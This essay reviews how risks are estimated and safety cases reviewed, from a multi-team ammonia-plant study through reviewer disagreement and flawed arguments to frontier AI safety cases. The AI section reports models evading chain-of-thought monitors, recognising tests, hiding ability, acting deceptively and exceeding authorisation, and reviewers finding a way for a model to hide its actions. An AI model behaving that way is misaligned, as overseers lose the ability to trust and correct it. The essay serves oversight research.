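In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams assessed the same plant, which stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. Ammonia is toxic, and the plant's largest tank held 15,000 tonnes of it at −33°C. The teams came from safety authorities, research institutes, a university and a consultancy. They had the same documents, visited the site together once and could question the staff. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results.

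All seven teams identified the most important hazards, but they disagreed about how often accidents would happen. Six of them calculated yearly frequencies for a common list of eleven accidents. For some accidents the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

This was partly because the teams had answered different questions. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, one team had considered 10 metres of pipe and two others 900 metres, and the teams disagreed about how many hours a year it was in use. The coordinators therefore specified these details and asked all the teams to calculate again.

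| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | After the teams shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Road tanker's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Most of the remaining differences were by a factor of 10 to 100. The teams used different databases of equipment failures, and some took different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to include.

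The estimates for the road tanker's unloading arm show why it is hard to say who was right. Five teams put the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 6.7 million and 1 in 170,000, while the sixth put it at 1 in 480. The sixth team considered four causes: the arm breaks, the tanker moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found failure data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. But it is easy to imagine a driver pulling away with the arm still attached, and a general failure rate for unloading arms may not cover that kind of accident.

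The spread of the estimates puts a lower limit on the largest error, even though nobody knows the true frequency. If the highest estimate is 14,000 times the lowest, at least one of those two teams was wrong by a factor of about 118 (the square root of 14,000) or more.

The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. If one of the pressurised tanks burst in calm weather, one team estimated that the zone in which at least 1% of people would die would reach 570 metres, while another estimated 3,800 metres. A town planner could allow houses a kilometre away on the first estimate but not on the second. For the rupture of a ship's tank, estimates ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because the teams disagreed about how much of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water.

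### What the teams agreed on

The six teams that calculated frequencies mostly agreed about which accidents were the most and least likely, as one would expect if each team's errors pushed all its estimates in the same direction. The seventh team ranked the accidents by how many independent failures each would require. It put the sudden rupture of a road tanker among the most likely, while the others put it among the least likely. The tanker's strong steel shell may be the only barrier between the ammonia and the air, and the seventh team's method counted barriers without considering their strength.

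The disagreement about numbers did not always affect the decision. The coordinators had invented a dense population around the plant, and the teams calculated how many people an accident would affect at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Their answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, but the limit in the Dutch criteria was 10, so the plant failed on every team's figures. If the limit had been 100, the verdict would have depended on which team did the assessment.

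A team's own margin of error is a poor guide to how far off its estimate may be. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, published by Aniello Amendola in 1986, in which each team's margin was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The true value must therefore have been outside some of those margins.

Regulators can make assessors agree by telling them which method to use. *Benchmark risk analysis models* compares five sets of tools available in the Netherlands, where official handbooks prescribe many of the failure rates and formulas. The results were largely within a factor of ten of each other, and they differed more where the handbooks were less specific. Prescribing a method makes assessments easier to compare, but it doesn't make them accurate. If a handbook's failure rate for pipes is ten times too low, every assessor who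 follows it will make the same error.

Researchers can check models of how gas spreads against measurements, but nobody can run a field trial to find out how often a tank bursts. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 teams modelled ammonia releases from field trials that other researchers had run in the 1980s and 1990s.

### Two readers of the same safety cases

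Reviewers of a safety case usually look for weak steps in its argument rather than recalculating the risk. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested this approach on three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked any reasoning they considered fallacious.

One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned air traffic control for all of Europe's airspace. The third was an argument that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

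| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste in clay | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The reviewers later withdrew one of the three objections to the waste case. Many of their other objections were substantive. One argument for the whole airspace went region by region and left out the handover of planes between controllers in neighbouring regions, which both reviewers noticed. In the case about vertical distance, four statements were supposed to show that the training of flight crews was valid, but three of them were only claims that someone had specified the training.

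Some of the disagreement in that case came from how the reviewers counted. Reviewer B marked the same faulty step 15 times, while reviewer A marked it four times and then ignored it. If that step counts as one problem, A found 12 problems and B found 4, and it was the only one they both found.

Low overlap suggests that both reviewers missed a good deal. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, so B seems to find about 40% of what is there. B found 8 in total, which suggests there are about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about 6 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers would tend to find the fallacies that are easiest to notice.

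When one reviewer catches half the problems, hiring a second helps only if the second catches problems the first missed. These results should therefore worry a regulator who relies on one reviewer more than a regulator who relies on several.

Both reviewers also considered the waste case the most convincing of the three overall. Like the ammonia teams, they agreed more closely on comparisons than on specific lists or numbers.

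The study was small, and Greenwell and colleagues did not design it to measure agreement. It also doesn't show how often reviewers are right, because nobody knew the correct list of fallacies and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is poor. A better test would plant known errors in some safety cases and leave others intact, then count the errors reviewers find and their false alarms. Experiments on safety cases are rare. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports one on whether notation influences the structure of the arguments people write, but it doesn't examine how reviewers judge them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins remark that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth what they cost.

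### When to trust an expert's estimate

Engineers often turn to expert judgement when they have no data, as the sixth ammonia team did. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) found little evidence that experts estimate the risk of major accidents better than other people.

People become good at a task by practising it and finding out how they did. An engineer who estimates that a tank will burst once in 100,000 years never finds out whether she was right, so thirty years of making such estimates may not improve them. Even where feedback exists, experts' advantage over lay people can be small. In one study, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than lay people at estimating death rates of the kind they used at work. Rae and Alexander report that the advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until later, but that experts still give narrower ranges than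 lay people.

They also cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' and lay people's judgements of risk. The studies showed that the two groups gave different answers, but none measured whether the experts' estimates were accurate.

Experts are more trustworthy when they reason from well-understood causes. An engineer can calculate how a fire will spread or whether a beam will hold, because a few physical laws determine the answer. Her expertise helps much less when it is unclear what the model should include. At the ammonia plant, a metallurgist could say a lot about how a steel arm breaks but little about how often drivers forget it is attached.

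A large forecasting competition identified "superforecasters" who repeatedly beat other entrants at predicting events in the news. But the organisers found them by their track records, and nobody can build a comparable one on accidents that happen once in 10,000 years.

Rae and Alexander recommend asking several experts and taking a simple average of their estimates. The error of that average is never larger than the experts' average error, and it is smaller whenever some experts guess too high and others too low. More complicated methods are popular, but Rae and Alexander found no evidence that they are more accurate. A review of one such method identified more than thirty papers applying it to shipping accidents, and none of them showed that it improved accuracy.

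When estimates differ by factors of thousands, however, the result depends heavily on the kind of average. For the road tanker's unloading arm, the ordinary average of the six estimates is about 1 in 2,800 a year, and almost all of it comes from the one pessimistic team. The geometric average, which treats "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" as equal errors, is about 1 in 230,000. Asking why one team was so worried would be more useful than averaging. Rae and Alexander also think that disagreement between experts is important information, and that experts should put more effort into describing risks and less into quantifying them.

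### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

Reviewers can examine a safety case without estimating anything by listing the reasons it could be wrong, which engineers call *defeaters*. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes an *eliminative argument*, in which confidence is the absence of doubt and increases as the engineers eliminate doubts one by one.

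Suppose a ferry company claims that a hull is sound because an ultrasonic survey found no cracks. A reviewer can raise three kinds of doubt:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the crew has reported water in the hold.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The surveyor may not have calibrated the instrument.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the evidence could be correct and the claim still false. The survey may have covered only the welds above the waterline.

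The company then has to answer each doubt with new evidence or admit that it remains. This suits reviewers, who can often recognise a missing answer even when they can't estimate a probability. For example, anyone could have objected that Boeing's pressure test on the 737 used a new fuselage section.

But the method covers only the doubts that someone raises. Engineers who answer 19 out of 20 doubts haven't established 95% confidence, since the remaining one might be the only one that matters, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Independent reviewers help find missing doubts, provided they write their lists before seeing each other's. If their lists barely overlap, there are probably more doubts to find.

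### Whether safety cases encourage confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to neglect the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage it, because the company has to show that its system is safe and chooses which evidence to present. She wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that a required process does not have this problem, because engineers simply follow it and nobody selects what to tell the regulator or leaves out unfavourable evidence (Leveson, 2014).

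Critics usually give the example of the Nimrod safety case, whose authors treated the aircraft as "safe anyway". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term *probative blindness* for activities that give people unwarranted reassurance about safety.

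Habli and colleagues, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies produce safety cases only at the end of development.

Whoever writes a required process decides what engineers will look at, and that person can be wrong too, a weakness that Leveson's reply doesn't address. For example, the FAA's inspection order for old 737s left out the joint that later failed on the Aloha plane. An airline that followed the order perfectly would have shown no confirmation bias but still missed the crack.

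Accident statistics could in principle settle the dispute. Leveson wrote in the 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so comparing it with other industries is weak evidence about safety cases. A fair comparison would need similar rigs regulated with and without safety cases, and enough accidents to detect a difference.

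A regulator can reduce the bias in a company's assessment by having someone else argue that the system is dangerous. Ord and colleagues suggest splitting an assessment between a "red" team that tries to show this and a "blue" team that tries to estimate the risk objectively, with repeated rounds of criticism. The red team will be biased too, but it will look for evidence that the company had no reason to seek.

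### Scoring confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, observe that a safety case is supposed to give people justified confidence in its main claim, which raises the question of how much. A number would be useful. For example, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for Level D software, and Rushby (2017) points out that engineers need some measure of what they lose by meeting fewer objectives.

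Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument. In most of them, a reviewer scores each piece of evidence and a formula combines the scores into one figure for the whole argument. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually given one example in which the formula produced a plausible number, without running experiments or checking past cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the same techniques produced implausible numbers, and concluded that nobody should recommend them for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

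A formula that averages a reviewer's confidence in each part of a safety case can hide a serious gap. Suppose a ferry's safety case has ten parts and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If she then learns that nobody ever inspected the hull, she changes one score to zero, but the average falls only to about 86% because the other nine parts, including lifeboats and radios, still score 95%.

If the formula multiplies the scores instead, ten parts at 95% give 60%. Splitting each part into two, with 95% confidence in each half, lowers the result to 36%, although the ship and the evidence are the same. A careful reviewer would lower her confidence in all the parts together only if she found new reasons for doubt when she divided them.

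Multiplying also assumes that the parts fail independently. Without that assumption, 95% confidence in each of ten parts implies only that the confidence in all ten together is between 50% and 95%, which is too wide a range for a regulator to decide whether the ferry may sail.

### The chance that the safety argument is flawed

A single number for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. Using the formula from Ord and colleagues, the overall risk is

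(999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/100) ≈ 1/100,000

This is 10,000 times the risk in the report, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which ones matter.

| Claimed risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
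| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

To lower the overall risk, engineers have to make a flaw in the assessment less likely, for instance by having someone else repeat the calculation, or show that such a flaw would be less dangerous. Claiming a lower probability of failure does not reduce the overall risk.

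Ord and colleagues developed the formula with particle accelerators in mind. Critics had worried that high-energy collisions might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or stars.

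One influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to mean that the system is dangerous. In 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. When they corrected for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than before.

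Physicists gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case those produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would need longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or those produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the earlier ones fail, and Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of them. But multiplying the chances of failure would assume that the arguments fail independently, and all three rely on some of the same physics.

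*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind this analysis, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough for a probability that small to affect a decision.

Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, the overall risk of it destroying the Earth must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster when it is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

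Physicists could try to give one. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, the accelerator produced a negatively charged clump of it, and the clump reacted readily with ordinary atoms. A mistake in a paper about cosmic rays does not make any of these conditions more likely. The dispute is therefore mostly about how worried someone who has never read the safety report should be, which can't be determined from the formula.

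Nor can the collider's record since then, because years without a disaster were almost certain even at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

### Objections to the formula

If a report estimates a risk at 1 in a billion, a flaw in its argument is mainly a reason to worry that the risk is understated, because the true probability could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary risks, a flawed argument might overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

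Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that dropping a pencil could not plausibly end the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value. In their original example, the formula turns a reported risk of 1 in a billion into 1 in a million. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still gives an overall risk of about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

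### Where the inputs could come from

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

If a reviewer gives these 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed.

Some data exist on errors in calculation. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest about 1 error per 1,000 simple calculations. For errors in models and theories, they have only examples. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction of one kind of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that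 the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

Benchmark exercises also provide evidence of how often large errors occur. After the ammonia teams had agreed on their assumptions, they produced 63 estimates of accident frequencies for a chemical plant, and at least one was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The minimum rate of errors that large was therefore about 1.6%, although the wrong estimate may have been too high rather than too low. The true rate could be much higher, because the teams may have shared errors that comparing their estimates would not reveal.

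The risk given a flaw is harder to estimate. For a familiar kind of system, a reviewer can start from the record of similar ones, such as the failure rate of about 1 in 50 for solid rocket motors. If no closely similar systems exist, her estimate will depend largely on how she imagines the system could fail.

The reviewer can still test the assessors' method on smaller accidents. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a method used to predict rare disasters correctly predicts common mishaps. Bursts of 15,000-tonne ammonia tanks are too rare to count, but a plant that has run for ten years has a record of leaking valves and badly connected flanges. If the assessors' method predicts two leaks and the maintenance log contains sixty, she has good reason to reject their estimate for the tank.

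## Safety cases for advanced AI and how they are reviewed

A reviewer can check a risk estimate for an ammonia plant that has run for ten years against its maintenance log. AI companies release new models every few months, so a reviewer may have to judge a model before it has any record. Researchers proposed safety cases for AI models in 2024, and by late 2026 OpenAI had introduced them for its own training.

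### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Two papers from 2024 brought them to frontier AI. In one, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments that a developer could make:

- *Inability*: the model cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards.
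- *Control*: the model cannot do it with the existing safeguards in place.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could do it but consistently behaves well.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

In the other, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research topic the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since mentioned them in their safety policies.

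### How developers review their own models

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing this training on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

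The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed measures. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating, and would store records of a model's actions where nobody can alter them. They would also have models try to break out of the *sandbox*, the closed computing environment where training takes place. If a monitoring system detected dangerous behaviour, it would alert someone on call and pause the run. The guidelines do not cover what happens once people start using the model.

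In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi would require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would give the board and technical staff a veto. Staff could record dissent in a *pre-mortem*, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The experiment on near misses supports this last proposal, because people tend to count a lucky escape as a success.

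OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes without live internet access, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to outsiders. The model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at the start, and more on the model's good behaviour as it gains access to other systems. Each stage gives reviewers some experience of the model before the next one exposes more people to it.

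Most of these reviewers work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers possible threats, evidence, safeguards and the company's past decisions. When Anthropic releases a new model, it compares the model's risks with those in the last report. Its policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances, and thezvi finds nothing in it that would stop a release until the company had passed a test. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety, but he objects that "they decide what is a good argument."

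### Outside reviewers and regulators

The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. With access to code, documents and some of the technical staff, the researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's models, including a way for a model to hide many of its actions. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers have not verified the repairs. The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, so outsiders cannot judge how much they missed.

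In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months to test four claims about *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer could reject any one of these claims without judging whether the model is safe overall.

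OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions. Still, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

Governments mostly let companies choose how to assess their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. OpenAI has committed to reconsidering its safety reports at least every six months under EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Britain's AISI writes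 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements.

Some proposals go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations that would require companies to undergo independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the two do not specify who would enforce this.

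### A safety case for a model that cannot hack

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be useful for serious cyberattacks. They chose an argument from inability because it is the simplest and best understood kind of safety argument, and cyberattacks because researchers already know a good deal about them. The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly.

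| Step | Example of a claim | What the developer offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | The model poses no unacceptable risk | A separate safety case for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control |
| Cyber risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | One argument for familiar kinds of attack and another for new ones |
| Particular attack | The model cannot help a technical non-expert attack vital infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | Earlier research and expert advice on which attacks to consider |
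| Test tasks | Results on the test tasks indicate how much help the model would be in real attacks | Expert opinion, or experiments with people |
| Results | The model scored no higher than apprentices at finding security flaws | Test results, and evidence that the testers followed good practice |

A reviewer can check the top level of a safety case before looking at any results. The developer has to show that it has listed all the major dangers and that they are acceptable together as well as separately. If ten dangers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the total would be about 1 in 100. But Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit, because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably. Without numbers, a reviewer can't add the dangers up.

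For familiar attacks, the developer tests only the easiest ones that could do serious harm. If the model can't help with those, it presumably can't help with anything harder. A security expert can check in advance whether the list leaves out an easy attack. The assumption that people and models find the same attacks easy is less certain. A model might be able to read a million lines of code, more than an apprentice could, but fail to fix a broken tool that the apprentice could fix in a minute.

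Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues instead want evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when it finds one and respond effectively. A reviewer can check that monitoring is in place and run a drill. For example, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access could time this, but only a real attack would show whether the company notices the attack soon enough to give the order. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

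Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim about new attacks with evidence but no argument. The missing argument matters because good monitoring limits damage only after an attack has begun, so the developer still has to explain why the damage done before the monitoring takes effect would be acceptable.

### Test tasks and real attacks

To measure hacking ability, testers use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. These tasks can overstate or understate the model's ability. If the solutions were in its training data, the model will look more capable than it is, which makes the developer too cautious but doesn't undermine an inability argument. A reviewer should worry more about anything that makes the test harder than a real attack, such as a short time limit or the absence of a human helper.

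She should also ask how the developer compared the model with apprentices. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of 50 tasks on average and the model solves 35%. Chance could move the model's score by about 13 percentage points either way, so the model might easily be as good as the average apprentice. And if some apprentices solved only 25%, the model already does better than them. The developer could avoid the first problem by using more tasks and the second by deciding in advance which score would count as too high. A reviewer can check whether it did both.

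### Drawing out a model's full ability

A failed task supports an inability argument only if the model attempted the task and could not do it. If a safeguard made the model refuse, the test measured the safeguard rather than the model's ability. Testers therefore have to switch off such refusals and give the model good instructions and useful tools.

Testers also have to try often enough. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain break-in 3% of the time, and each attempt is independent. If testers try 20 times, there is a 54% chance that they never see it succeed. A criminal who tries 200 times has a 99.8% chance of at least one success, and can usually tell when a break-in has worked. A reviewer can count the attempts in the logs, but she can't know what users will come up with after the release. Someone may write better instructions or connect the model to a tool that the testers did not have.

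Developers can no longer use this template for the strongest models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. The company therefore has to argue that its safeguards work or that the models behave well. Both arguments depend on how a model behaves when it is able to do harm, which is harder to test than whether it can solve a puzzle.

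### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a weld, which is as strong during an inspection as it is at sea, an AI model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call this tendency *evaluation awareness*. A model could behave well only because it recognises the test. It could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which would invalidate an inability argument too.

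Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test scenarios, the 3 ÷ *n* rule puts its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%, provided the scenarios resemble real use. But if it recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all of them, the clean result would be no evidence of how it behaves outside a test.

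Testers can check a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it recognises a test. They may miss cases where it recognises the test but doesn't write that down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models had similar results on most of OpenAI's tests of *alignment*, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend. thezvi concludes that similar results are a step backwards, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. The results could also mean that the models behave equally well, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

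Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track evaluation awareness and stop if it passed a set limit. They would also hide the chain of thought from the programs that grade a model in training, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. A reviewer can check both measures in advance. She can also ask testers to build scenarios from real work and compare how the model behaves when it mentions a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

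Even so, some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Evaluation awareness may not have been the cause, since a model that works for longer also has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic likewise argued, in a November 2026 paper, that single-question tests may not show how a model behaves over a conversation.

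### Whether AI safety cases leave out the most useful part

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without doing the work that makes safety cases useful. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of its design. Testing the engine by firing birds at it is only one step in the argument that it is safe. Most AI safety cases instead concern a finished model, which developers consider safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

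In the older method, which Feakins and colleagues call *through-life*, engineers list the hazards before they build anything. They then decide how to reduce those hazards at each stage until the system goes out of use. An AI developer could change the early stages of training so that a model learns less about biological weapons, or reject a design that performs better but whose reasoning people can't follow. Without such work, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms a decision already made. They add that advocates of safety cases for AI justify them by their use in other industries, which is a poor reason if the advocates leave out what those industries do.

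This criticism is fair to the cyber template, which Goemans and colleagues wrote mainly for deployment decisions. It applies less to OpenAI's newer guidelines, which would have developers examine training data, grading and the results of earlier runs before continuing. But those guidelines cover only one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages. A grading program that rewards cheating in training may produce a model that misreports its work to customers months later.

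Through-life analysis is also harder for AI than for engines. Boeing's engineers could explain how a tear strap would redirect a crack, even though they were wrong about some cracks. AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do, so they find out by testing the resulting model. Much of their through-life evidence would therefore come from the kind of tests that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient.

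Feakins and colleagues report a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, which is also Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. thezvi similarly says of Anthropic's policy that a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

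Goemans and colleagues defend the method by arguing that developers already infer safety from test results without spelling out the steps. Writing down those steps shows where people disagree. For example, a table of test scores would not have revealed the gap in their own template's treatment of new attacks. Feakins and colleagues could find it only because the template included both the claim and its evidence.

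Greenblatt and the defenders may both be right, since writing a safety case could make its authors overconfident and still help other people find their mistakes. If so, a safety case is most useful when someone other than its authors decides whether to accept it and is free to say no. That person also has to read the case, which most of the Nimrod's reviewers did not do.

A recent decision by OpenAI gives Greenblatt some support. In September 2026, the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by citing these results rather than a structured argument. Nobody can check the decision in hindsight, because without a release nobody will find out whether the model would have caused serious harm.

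Researchers could test whether safety cases help reviewers. They could train some models to secretly misbehave and leave others unaltered. One group of reviewers would get the models' test results, and another would get the same results with a safety case. The researchers would then see which group rejects more of the bad models and fewer of the good ones.

### Short records and exact copies

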